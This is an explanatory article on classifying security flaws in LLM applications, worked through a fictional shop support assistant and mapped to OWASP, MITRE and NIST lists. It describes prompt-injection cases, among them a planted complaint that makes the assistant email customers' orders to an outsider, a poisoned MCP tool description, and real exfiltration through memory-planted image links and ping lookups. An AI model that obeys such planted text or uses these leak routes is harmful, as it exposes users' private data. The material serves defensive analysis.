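# How to classify security vulnerabilities in AI applications: prompt injection, data leakage, tools, MCP, retrieval, agents, models, multimodal inputs and supply chain

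## The parts of an AI application and where an attacker can reach them

A large language model (LLM) is trained to continue text, and by itself it only produces text. An LLM application is the larger program that gathers instructions, messages and documents, passes them to the model, and acts on the output. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and programs that answer a company's mail. Some security flaws in these applications are mistakes that web developers have made for decades, such as a missing access check. Others exist only because the application uses a model, which may follow an instruction that a stranger put in an email. Classifying a flaw means working out which kind it is, which determines who has to fix it and what would count as a fix.

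The name of an attack is rarely enough to classify a vulnerability. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent (an LLM application that carries out a series of actions towards a goal) with permission to write to a database. Classification therefore starts with identifying the parts of the system and who can reach them.

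### One request, start to finish

Suppose an online shop for kitchen appliances has a support assistant that employees use through a web page. The assistant reads customers' emails, including their screenshots, and searches a document store of help articles, policies and closed cases. It connects to two MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol. The shop runs one, which looks up orders, and an outside delivery firm runs the other, which tracks parcels. The assistant keeps notes on customers between sessions. It can send email, and it can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. The shop rents the model from a provider.

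A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and attaches a screenshot of her order. An employee opens the case and types a short request to deal with it. The application then assembles a prompt.

The system prompt comes first and contains the developers' standing instructions, such as how to address customers, what the returns policy allows and when to offer a refund. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) compares it to the core program logic of ordinary software, with the model as the general-purpose engine that executes it. The tool descriptions belong to the same part of the prompt. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can ask the application to run, and each one has a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define tools*, the company's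 API builds a single system prompt with the tool definitions ahead of the developer's own instructions. On a platform that works this way, the delivery firm's description of its tracking tool would sit in the most privileged part of the shop's prompt, although nobody at the shop wrote it.

The application adds memory next. In the design that *MemLineage* (2026) describes, either the host program or the agent writes entries to a store, and a search step picks a few to insert into the next prompt. The application then adds the employee's message, the customer's email and the screenshot, and also searches the document store. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the usual search method. The retriever turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the stored passages with the nearest embeddings and appends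 their text to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

The model's first output is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The model runs nothing itself. The application reads the request, calls the orders server, appends the result and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the job is done, in this case ending with a refund for the kettle, an email to the customer, a new note in memory and a summary on the employee's screen. The application also logs the whole exchange.

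### One stream of text

By the end of that request, the context window (everything the model reads at one step) holds the developers' rules, the delivery firm's tool description, an employee's request, a stranger's email and excerpts from old cases. The application labels these pieces with roles. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a system instruction is meant to outrank a user's instruction, which is meant to outrank anything from a document or a tool. But the labels are only more text in the same sequence. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists this ranking as one of the trust boundaries of a rented model, but one that, unlike the others, "has no enforcement point in current models".

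Engineers have solved similar problems in other systems by separating commands from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how the telephone network once carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to it, until a redesign in the 1980s gave the signals their own channel. Parameterised queries stop a database from reading a user's entry as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds the example of the no-execute bit, which stops a processor from running memory that holds data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns against relying on the comparison for reassurance. Those fixes work because a database or a processor handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts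 the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can reduce the risk by marking the data or training the model to prefer the system prompt, but neither measure creates a boundary between instructions and data.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that better training cannot guarantee that a model separates instructions from data. The model first turns each token into an embedding, which doesn't record the token's origin. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. If both origins are equally likely, any procedure that tries to recover the origin from the model's internal representations has an error rate of at least ½ × (1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the trusted and untrusted representations, which is 0 if they have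 the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the best possible procedure would still be wrong 5% of the time.

The overlap is obvious for raw embeddings, but the paper assumes it for deeper layers, where the model has already mixed in position and role labels. That part of the argument depends on the assumption, which some evidence supports. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from a model's internal activity. They then put a whole conversation about gardening under the "user" label. The classifier still scored passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, at 85% on average, and hardly at all as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier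 measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Pant and colleagues exempt some designs from their result, among them a policy engine outside the model that decides which tool calls go through. The shop has a very small one. Its refund limit sits in the code of the refund function, and no wording in an email can raise it. (Nothing in that code prevents a second refund, though.)

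### Six terms

MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, part of a public catalogue of software mistakes, distinguishes between weaknesses and vulnerabilities, though people often use the words interchangeably. A *weakness* is a general type of mistake that can contribute to vulnerabilities, such as showing untrusted text on a web page without first making it inert. A *vulnerability* is an exploitable flaw that results from a weakness in a particular product. For example, the shop's staff page shows the subject lines of emails without making them inert. An *attack* is an adversary's deliberate act, such as sending an email with a script in its subject line. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also count flaws that people can only trigger by accident as vulnerabilities. This definition is broader than MITRE's, and the difference matters for models because they sometimes do the wrong thing with no attacker present.

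The *attack surface* is the set of places where someone untrusted can put data into a system or get data out. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes points where an attacker can cause an effect on the system. The shop's public support address is part of its attack surface.

A *trust boundary* is a point where data passes from a party the system does not trust to a part that it does, as when a customer's email enters the prompt. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public internet and a private network as a familiar case, and advises developers to consider validating or blocking whatever crosses. For rented models Zhou and colleagues draw five of these boundaries:

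- between the caller and the provider's API;
- between customers who share the same machines;
- inside the context window;
- between the customer and the provider;
- between the provider and its own suppliers.

It is less clear which side the model itself belongs on. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place its weights, the numbers that training produced, in the trusted base, the parts whose compromise undermines everything else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out of that base and calls for protections that hold whatever the model does. The two positions overlap, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun also treat the model's output as untrusted code. A company can trust that nobody has tampered with the weights and still distrust the model's output, so tampered weights and manipulated output belong in different classes.

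A *sink* is an operation that can do harm if an attacker controls its input, such as the refund function. *MemLineage* lists file writes, financial transfers, outbound web requests and code execution among the operations that need careful handling. In the database attack described in MITRE's glossary, the code reads an input, checks it badly, builds a query from it and sends the query to the server, which processes it. In the assistant, the input passes from an email through the prompt to a tool call, and the weak check is the model's interpretation of the text.

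### The assistant's entry points and exits

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, advises breaking an application into its parts before ranking its threats, and listing its entry points, exit points, assets and trust levels. The invented assistant has the following entry and exit points.

| Point | Direction | What passes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | In, before launch | Text that shaped the model | The provider, and anyone whose writing it collected |
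| Model weights | In, before launch | The model itself | The provider |
| Software packages | In, before launch and at each update | Code libraries | Their maintainers |
| System prompt | In | Standing instructions | The shop's developers |
| Employee's message | In | Requests | Support staff |
| Email | In | Subject, body, attached files | Anyone who knows the address |
| Screenshots | In | Images, and any words in them | Anyone who knows the address |
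| Document store | In | Articles, policies, closed cases | The shop's writers; customers, through the closed cases |
| Tool descriptions | In | Text about each tool | The shop; for parcel tracking, the delivery firm |
| Results from the orders server | In | Purchase records | The shop; customers, through names and delivery notes |
| Results from the tracking server | In | Parcel status | The delivery firm |
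| Memory | Out, then in again later | Notes on customers | The model, working from whatever it has read |
| Staff page | Out | Answers, links, images | The model picks the content; the page's code settles what the browser loads |
| Outgoing mail | Out | Messages | The model picks the address and the text |
| Refunds | Out | Up to $200 each time | The model picks the order and amount; code sets the limit |
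| Calls to the MCP servers | Out | Order numbers, names, addresses | The model picks the content; the shop or the delivery firm receives it |
| Calls to the model provider | Out | The whole context window | The application sends it; the provider receives it |
| Logs | Out, and in again if an LLM reads them | Prompts, outputs, tool calls | The shop's engineers and its logging company; the contents come from everyone above |

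The last column is the most open to dispute, because parts that look internal can contain text written by customers. Customers wrote half of every closed case in the document store, and a customer typed the delivery note on the orders server, even though the shop runs that server. When a row has two names in the last column, a trust boundary runs through that part of the application.

The parts in the top three rows are in place before anyone sends a message, so an attacker can target them without contacting the shop. According to Zhou and colleagues, such an attacker typically aims to plant a backdoor in the model (hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers) or to take control of the machine that hosts it. Because the shop rents its model, its risk of a machine takeover comes mainly from the packages.

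Exits are easy to miss, as two real cases in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* show. In the first, a malicious document or website planted instructions in the memory of the ChatGPT app for macOS. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. In the second, the coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it allowed ping, which tests whether another computer responds, without approval. Ping first looks up the other computer's name, and that lookup carried the stolen secrets out. Images and connection tests don't look like ways to send data, so the table includes a row for what the staff page loads.

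The first step in classifying any flaw is to draw this table, because its rows help answer the later questions, especially who supplied the harmful input and which sink it reached. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also begins its advice by mapping where untrusted data enters. Published lists of entry points can be incomplete. Microsoft (2026), in guidance on secure development, lists prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, memory and external APIs. Tool descriptions might count as plugins, but logs are missing. Zhou and colleagues' list of what goes into a prompt omits tool descriptions, which they treat as the developer's property, although someone else writes those descriptions when the application uses an outside MCP server.

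Suppose an attacker takes over the delivery firm's server and adds an instruction to the tracking tool's description to include each customer's order history in every call. The assistant does so. An investigator whose table has no row for tool descriptions checks the email, the screenshot and the retrieved documents, finds nothing wrong, and files the leak as a model error. The developers then reword the system prompt but leave the malicious description in place.

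David C recommends logging full inputs and outputs so that defenders can spot an attack while the attacker is still refining it. This is sound advice, but it gives the shop a second copy of everything its customers have written. If a customer's address then turns up outside the company, someone who hasn't listed logs as part of the application will suspect the model and ask the provider for stricter refusals. The address may instead have leaked through a log file that too many people could open, which is an ordinary access-control flaw that no change to the model would fix.

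## The questions that sort a flaw into a class

Security staff tend to file flaws in LLM applications under nine names: prompt injection, data leakage, retrieval, tools, MCP, agents, models, multimodal inputs and supply chain. These names describe different kinds of things, so one flaw can fit several of them. Prompt injection is a mechanism in which a model treats input as instructions and so acts against the intentions of the developer or user. Data leakage is a harm. Retrieval, tools, MCP, agents, models and multimodal inputs are places in a system, and supply chain is a route by which a bad component arrives. For example, if a customer's email contains instructions that make a shop's AI assistant send out somebody else's address, the flaw is both prompt injection and data leakage.

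Published flaws overlap in this way. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) used OWASP's ten categories of LLM risk to label 100 GitHub security advisories (public notices about flaws in open-source packages) by hand. Sixty-three fitted one category and 37 needed several. Of the 18 that involved prompt injection, 10 also involved improper output handling, 10 involved excessive agency (more functions, permissions or independence than the task needs), and 7 carried all three labels. Those three labels describe successive steps of one attack, in which planted text influences the model, the application passes the model's output along unchecked, and a tool with too much authority acts on it.

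One remedy is to record place and mechanism separately. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) do this for 85 papers on agent security in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, because they found that researchers use attack names inconsistently. They assign each flaw to one of four layers of the agent and to a type of attack. The layers still overlap, however. The survey lists corruption of a knowledge base under the reasoning layer in one table and under the interaction layer in another. Either choice is defensible, since a document store holds what the agent knows and outsiders may be able to write to it.

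### Five questions

Five questions pull the mechanism, place, harm and route apart:

1. Does the exploit need the model to act?
2. Where did the attacker's data enter?
3. What turned it into an effect?
4. What did the attack harm?
5. Was a component already bad when it arrived?

The first question is whether a flaw depends on the model's behaviour or is an ordinary bug in software that happens to contain a model. If it depends on the model's behaviour, the attacker is usually exploiting privileges that they don't have themselves. In an essay for Britain's cyber security centre, the NCSC, David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into making a request for them. Developers can normally fix this flaw, but David C thinks they can't fix it in a language model.

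The second and third questions trace the attack from input to effect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls this approach source-sink analysis. The attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which turns that influence into an effect. A report that names only one of these is incomplete. Identifying the sink also shows where to put a limit, such as the shop's cap on refunds.

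Harm comes fourth because the same harm can happen in very different ways. A customer's address might leak through an email the assistant sends, a search that ignores permissions, or a log. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want anyone reporting a leak to specify where the data was, because measures that stop a model memorising its training data don't prevent a search from returning too much.

The answer to the fifth question can depend on who is classifying the flaw. The people who maintain a package would call a bug in it a coding mistake, while everyone who installed the package would call it a supply-chain flaw. This is partly why supply chain was the most common label in Shifat and colleagues' sample, applied to 44 of the 100 advisories.

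A flaw takes every name in the table below for which the answer is yes. The numbers in brackets refer to the five questions.

| Name | What it describes | Question that decides it | Surface it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Mechanism | Did the model follow the attacker's input as instructions? (1) | Everything in the context window |
| Data leakage | Harm | Did information reach someone who should not have it? (4) | Every exit, including logs and the links and images a page loads |
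| Retrieval | Place | Did the attack pass through the document store or its search? (2, 3) | Stored documents, embeddings, search results, access checks |
| Tools | Place | Did a tool call do the damage? (3) | Tool arguments, permissions and results |
| MCP | Place | Does the flaw lie in an MCP server or the connection to it? (2, 3) | Servers, tool descriptions, logins between application and server |
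| Agents | Place | Did the attack use stored memory, the agent's identity or another agent? (2, 3) | Memory, credentials, messages between agents |
| Models | Place | Does the flaw lie in the training or the weights, or did the attacker copy them? (2, 4) | Training data, weights, the interface that answers queries |
| Multimodal inputs | Place | Did the attacker's data enter as an image, audio or video? (2) | Media files and the software that decodes them |
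| Supply chain | Route | Was a component already bad when it arrived? (5) | Packages, model files, datasets and tools from other parties |

### Does the exploit need the model to act?

A flaw in a product that includes a model may not involve the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) is built on this distinction. An *LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability* is one that a model's action triggers, so the exploit cannot work without it. An *LLM-ecosystem vulnerability* is in a system that includes a model, but the model's action does not trigger it.

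The model can act in three ways. It can write something that another program runs, such as code or a database query. It can choose a tool or fill in the tool's arguments. Or it can produce ordinary output that other code displays or parses unsafely.

Two flaws with CVE numbers, which identify individual publicly known vulnerabilities, show the difference. CVE-2024-11394 affects Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading and running models. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Trax Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024), the library did not properly check model files before rebuilding program objects from them, a step called deserialisation. An attacker who got someone to open a malicious file or page could run code on that person's machine. This happens while the file loads, without the model reading a prompt or producing any text,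 and programmers knew about this type of mistake long before language models existed.

CVE-2025-46725 affects Langroid, a framework for building LLM applications. One of its agents answers questions about tables of data by having the model write a query plan, which includes a field for a calculation. Langroid passed that calculation to a function that evaluates text as code, according to *CVE-2025-46725 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. An attacker who influenced the model could therefore replace the calculation with a command and take over the host. Version 0.53.15 cleans the input by default.

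Both flaws let an attacker run code, and both are in software that AI developers install. The fix for the Transformers flaw is to load model files safely, and changing how the model treats instructions would not help. This flaw also belongs under supply chain because the file was already bad when it arrived. In the Langroid case, the attack passes through the model, and the dangerous step is evaluating the model's output. A company that installed an older version of Langroid could fairly call this a supply-chain flaw too.

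To find more such cases, Ma and colleagues took the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software. They collected matching entries from three vulnerability databases and removed duplicates, which left 2,888 records. Five researchers then reviewed the records in three steps:

1. They identified the point where an attacker could supply data and decided whether the vulnerability had anything to do with LLMs.
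2. They reconstructed the exploit, tracing how the attacker's data, the model's output, tool calls and application code led to the dangerous operation.
3. They judged whether the model's action met the definition.

The first step removed 2,772 records and left 116. Of these, 41 were in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 75 were ecosystem vulnerabilities. The researchers counted a case as in-the-loop only if it had enough evidence, so 41 is a cautious count. Their procedure also shows that investigators can often answer the first of the five questions only provisionally at the start, because they may have to trace the whole path before knowing whether the model was necessary.

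The 41 cases fall into five subtypes, according to what happens to the model's output.

| Subtype | Cases | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | 20 | The application runs code that the model wrote | Langroid, CVE-2025-46725 |
| Generated queries | 7 | A database runs a query that the model wrote | LlamaIndex, CVE-2024-12911 |
| Agent or tool actions | 7 | The model picks a privileged tool or its arguments | mcp-markdownify-server, CVE-2025-5273 |
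| Output rendering | 4 | A page displays the model's output as live content | ChuanhuChatGPT, CVE-2024-3402 |
| Output parsing or dispatch | 3 | Code that interprets the output handles it unsafely | vLLM, CVE-2025-9141 |

Just over half of the 41 (51.2%) were rated critical. That is plausible because so many of them end with an attacker running code, but a rating can depend on the version of the scoring system used. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the Langroid flaw 9.8 out of 10 (critical) under version 3 of the standard scoring system and 8.1 (high) under version 4.

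In-the-loop flaws make up 1.4% of the 2,888 records, but Huntr also lists general computing frameworks that have nothing to do with language models. Among the 116 related records, the share is 35%. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 529 vulnerabilities from 77 projects used to build LLM systems and found 24 (4.5%) in which the application trusted the model's output without checking it. Eleven of those led to code injection, so running the model's code is the largest group in both studies. The two studies are not independent, because Wang and colleagues took about two-thirds of their cases from Huntr. Both also rely on published records, which may miss flaws in commercial products that the owner fixed quietly.

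Even with that gap, someone who finds a flaw in an AI package should expect an ordinary coding mistake, since Shifat and colleagues found no new type in the advisories they studied. GitHub's records have no field for whether a model was involved, so an investigator has to work this out from the description.

The phrase "LLM-specific" can hide the distinction. Wang and colleagues use it for flaws that affect something peculiar to LLM systems, such as a model file or prompt template. They apply it to 98 of their 529 cases, including 28 in which software loaded a model file unsafely. By Ma and colleagues' narrower definition, those 28 are ecosystem flaws, like the one in Transformers. The broader definition helps a company list what it needs to protect, but the narrower one is more useful for choosing a repair because it identifies the cases where someone must decide what the application may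 do with a model's output.

Those repairs are harder to get right. Ma and colleagues ran five automated repair tools with four models on their 116 cases and counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every test attack and kept the normal functions working. On average the tools repaired 25.8% of the in-the-loop flaws, about 11 percentage points less than for ecosystem flaws. The LlamaIndex case shows a typical failure. The application ran model-written queries directly, so a malicious query could create files on the server by making the database attach a new file. One tool's repair blocked queries containing dangerous keywords, including harmless queries that used "attach" as part of a name. The developers instead used the database's permission system to refuse the attach operation itself.

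David C's pessimism need not extend to the code around the model. LlamaIndex's developers fixed the vulnerability without making the model immune to manipulation, by stopping the database from acting on the manipulated model's output. Ma and colleagues tested repairs by feeding the application predetermined malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, since whether an attacker can get a particular model to produce such an output is a separate problem. An investigator can do the same. If a harmful output does damage once it reaches the next piece of code, that code has a flaw, even if today's model would refuse to produce the output.

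### Sorting by lifecycle stage

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang instead propose sorting flaws by the stage in a system's life at which they arise. The eight stages are data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment (teaching a trained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones), packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance. They argue that a single attack name can cover too many problems. An attacker can "poison" pretraining data, a document store, a tool description or an agent's memory. Deduplication and scanning help protect pretraining data, while a document store needs limits on who can add to it and labels that record where each passage came from.

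Sorting by stage works better than the five questions before anyone has found a flaw. Each stage has an owner and a set of defences, so a company can use the stages to divide up the work. The shop rents its model, so the provider is responsible for the first three stages. The shop and the provider share responsibility for packaging, and the shop is largely responsible for the remaining four stages. Sorting by stage also suits weaknesses in training that may go unused for years, because they have no entry point or effect to trace yet.

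Counting known flaws by stage can show a security team where to look first. Wang and colleagues sorted their 529 vulnerabilities into 12 kinds of component. Applications and their user interfaces had 210 and platforms for logging and running models had 124, together 63% of the total, while agent frameworks had 41. These counts partly reflect where bounty hunters chose to search. Counting research papers instead would lead to different priorities. Of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 56 dealt with attacks on what an agent reads and only 4 with attacks on what it does. The reviewers attribute this to convenience, since anyone with access to a model can test malicious prompts without building a working agent.

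Sorting flaws by stage is less useful after an attack has happened. In Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's own example, a poisoned document in a retrieval store makes the model reveal its prompt and call a tool that has too many permissions. The attack involves three stages, and listing them doesn't show developers where to block it.

### Two flaws in the support assistant

The first flaw is the staff page's weakness to scripts in email subject lines.

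The exploit does not need the model, because the page prints the subject line itself and the attack would work with the assistant switched off. The data entered through the public email address and took effect when the employee's browser ran the script, which can do whatever the employee's login allows. The flaw did not arrive in a third-party component, assuming the shop's own developers wrote the page. This is cross-site scripting, an old web flaw. Of the nine names, only data leakage might fit, if the script copies customer records.

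Suppose the developers make subject lines safe, but the assistant copies the same script into its summary of the case. The browser runs it again because of the same type of coding mistake. This time the script came through the model's output, so the flaw belongs with output rendering. Telling the model to leave scripts out of its summaries would not be a proper fix. In the ChuanhuChatGPT case, a repair tool cleaned the model's output on the usual path through the code, but messages on another path were not cleaned. The developers restored the cleaning at the point of display, which every message has to pass through.

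The second flaw starts when a customer complains about a toaster and adds a paragraph addressed to the assistant. In it, the customer claims that company policy requires sending a copy of each customer's order history to an outside auditor, and gives an email address. An employee closes the case, and the complaint goes into the document store. Weeks later, another customer writes about a toaster. The search finds the old complaint, and the assistant looks up the new customer's orders and emails them to that address.

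This exploit does need the model, which treated a stranger's paragraph as policy. The answer to the second question has two parts, because the text arrived by email and then reached the model through the document store. Recording only the document store would hide the customer's part in the attack. The mail tool let the text cause harm because it accepts any address. The harm is the loss of a customer's private data. Although the document was malicious, the shop created it from its own mail, so it is clearer to keep "supply chain" for things the shop installs, buys or rents.

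The flaw therefore belongs to four classes: prompt injection, retrieval, tools and data leakage. It is not an MCP flaw because the MCP server that supplied the order history correctly answered a legitimate type of request. Deleting the old complaint would remove one copy of the planted text. Restricting the mail tool to the address on the customer's account would prevent this leak, whichever document carried the instruction.

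## The published lists and what each one is for

The toaster complaint that made the shop's assistant email out a customer's orders belongs to four of the nine classes. A report sent outside the shop will usually also need a label from a published list, and the lists don't all classify the same kind of thing. OWASP's list for LLM applications includes LLM01, prompt injection, which is a *risk*, something that can go wrong and that a team should plan for. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection, which is a *technique*, something an attacker does. CWE, MITRE's catalogue of *weaknesses*, includes CWE-1427, for programs that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the data from the developers' instructions. All three labels fit the toaster flaw, and a report can include all of them.

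| List | Unit | Keeper | Edition | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | Risk | OWASP | 2026 edition, published August 2026 | Checking an application that contains a model |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risk | OWASP | 2026 edition, published December 2025 | Checking a system that takes actions |
| MCP Top 10 | Risk | OWASP | Beta | Checking MCP servers and connections to them |
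| GenAI Data Security risks | Risk, with an attack scenario | OWASP | Companion guide 1.0, February 2025 | Following sensitive data through a system |
| AI 100-2 | Type of attack, with defences | NIST | 2025 edition | Agreeing on what terms mean |
| ATLAS | Tactic and technique | MITRE | Numbered releases | Describing what an attacker did |
| CWE | Weakness | MITRE | Numbered releases | Naming the mistake in the software |

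Someone who wants to know what to check in an application should start with the OWASP lists. OWASP describes the LLM list as an "awareness document". It names only the risks that practitioners consider most serious, and its entries overlap. The entries in the data security list are more detailed. According to the project page *GenAI Data Security Initiative*, each one gives an attack scenario, the attacker's capabilities, the impact, and defences marked for organisations that buy their system, build it, or do both. The shop rents its model but wrote its own staff page, so it would need the defences for both buyers and builders. The entries in the MCP Top 10 may still change, so a report that cites it should give the date.

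ATLAS is more useful after an attack. Its tactics are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or getting data out, and its techniques are ways of achieving them. An investigator can describe the toaster attack as a sequence of tactics and techniques, although this won't identify the shop's mistake. NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning. It sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. It helps when two teams use "poisoning" for different attacks.

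CWE labels the mistake itself. Besides CWE-1427, it has CWE-1426, for programs that don't properly check a generative model's output. The Langroid flaw, in which the framework ran a model-written calculation as code, fits both CWE-1426 and CWE-94 (code injection), a much older entry from which a programmer can learn more about what to repair. The two AI entries are so broad that a narrower one is worth adding wherever it applies.

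### The ten entries of the 2026 LLM list

Steve Wilson began work on the LLM list in the spring of 2023. In the O'Reilly book chapter *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he describes collecting research papers, summarising them with ChatGPT, and asking it for a draft modelled on OWASP's older list for web applications. The 2026 edition is the third version. The table below matches its entries to the nine classes. The older numbers come from Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for LLM applications.

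| 2026 entry | What it covers | Nearest class | 2025 number | 2023 number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Prompt injection; multimodal inputs | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Private data gets out, by any channel | Data leakage | LLM02 | LLM06 |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs | Tools; agents | LLM06 | LLM08 |
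| LLM04 Supply Chain | Models, data or platforms from other parties are bad | Supply chain | LLM03 | LLM05 |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker corrupts data used in training, embedding or retrieval | Models; retrieval | LLM04 | LLM03 |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, blocks the service or lets someone copy the model | Models, for copying; otherwise none | LLM10 | LLM04 |
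| LLM07 Misinformation | Wrong but credible output influences a person or a program | None | LLM09 | LLM09 |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts instructions or other hidden text from the prompt | Data leakage | LLM07 | None |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Similarity search or stored embeddings have flaws | Retrieval | LLM08 | None |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Other code uses the model's output without checking it | Tools, in a broad sense | LLM05 | LLM02 |

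MCP has no entry of its own. A malicious MCP server would come under supply chain, and one with too much access would come under excessive agency.

The match for retrieval is looser than it looks in the table. LLM09 covers flaws in the search itself, such as returning another customer's records, and many of these do damage even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. In the toaster case, the search worked as designed and the text did contain instructions, so LLM09 would be a poor choice even though the attack passed through retrieval. The flaw gets LLM01 for the instructions, LLM02 for the leaked orders, and LLM03 because the mail tool accepted any address. Someone could also argue for LLM05, since the complaint corrupted the document store.

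OWASP's document includes a diagram that helps explain why one incident often gets several labels. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese developer site, describes the diagram as three rings, with ways in on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre. The amplifiers are excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. They rarely start an attack, but they determine how much damage a successful injection can do. Excessive agency can also be a way in, when a tool the agent called earlier turns out to be malicious.

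### Two entries outside the nine classes

*Unbounded consumption* means an application lets people use the model without effective limits. An attacker can spend almost nothing while making the victim pay for a lot of computation. The result may be an outage, a ruinous bill, or enough answers to train a copy of the model. Of these, only copying the model fits one of the nine classes.

A limit on the number of requests doesn't solve this, because requests vary so much in cost. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated calls to the model and retries of failed steps. If the shop accepts 50 emails an hour from any one address, and somebody finds a message that makes the assistant call the model 200 times, that person can still trigger 10,000 calls an hour from one address. The shop needs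 a cap on spending and on the steps the assistant may take for each case. Those caps would also stop an assistant that gets stuck in a loop without an attacker.

*Misinformation* is output that is wrong, incomplete or unsupported but credible enough that a person or program acts on it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a vulnerability that doesn't exist and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. No attacker is involved, and the wrong ticket would not be a vulnerability under MITRE's definition because there is nothing to exploit, but it might be one under Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's broader definition.

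Misinformation is easy to confuse with improper output handling. Respan explains that misinformation is wrong output, while improper output handling means other code uses the output unsafely. If the shop's assistant tells a customer she has 90 days to return a kettle when the policy allows 30, that is misinformation, even if the staff page displays the answer safely. If the assistant summarises an email correctly but the summary runs a script in the browser, that is improper output handling. If an attacker put the 90-day figure in a help article, the wrong answer is the harm, and the flaw also belongs under retrieval.

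### The model as a component and as an actor

OWASP separates its LLM and agentic lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers the model as an application component that takes input and returns output. The agentic list covers the model as an actor that can call tools, keep memory between sessions, and cause effects in other systems. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the difference more simply as one between systems that generate content and systems that take autonomous action.

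The shop's assistant can issue refunds, send email and keep notes, so it is an actor by this definition. The script in its case summary is still a component flaw, because it depends only on how the page treats a piece of text. The distinction therefore applies to individual flaws as well as to whole products. It isn't sharp even in the lists themselves, since excessive agency is on the LLM list although it is about what a model can do with tools. OWASP advises reading both lists, and its exploit round-up for the third quarter of 2026 labelled every case with entries from both. For classification, the distinction is a reason to consult the second list whenever the application has tools or memory, but it does not add a tenth class.

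### How OWASP ranked the entries

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by a vote of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, it also used data on past incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and built classifiers to sort them. The classifiers sorted 6,639 incidents, and the other 1,075 (14%) had too little detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the practitioners.

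OWASP presumably combined scores rather than ranks, so that a large lead in the vote could offset a low score on incidents. It can't have simply averaged the ranks. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have ranked 11th at best. With those weights, its average rank would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 at best. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the incidents agreed, would average about 2 and take first place.

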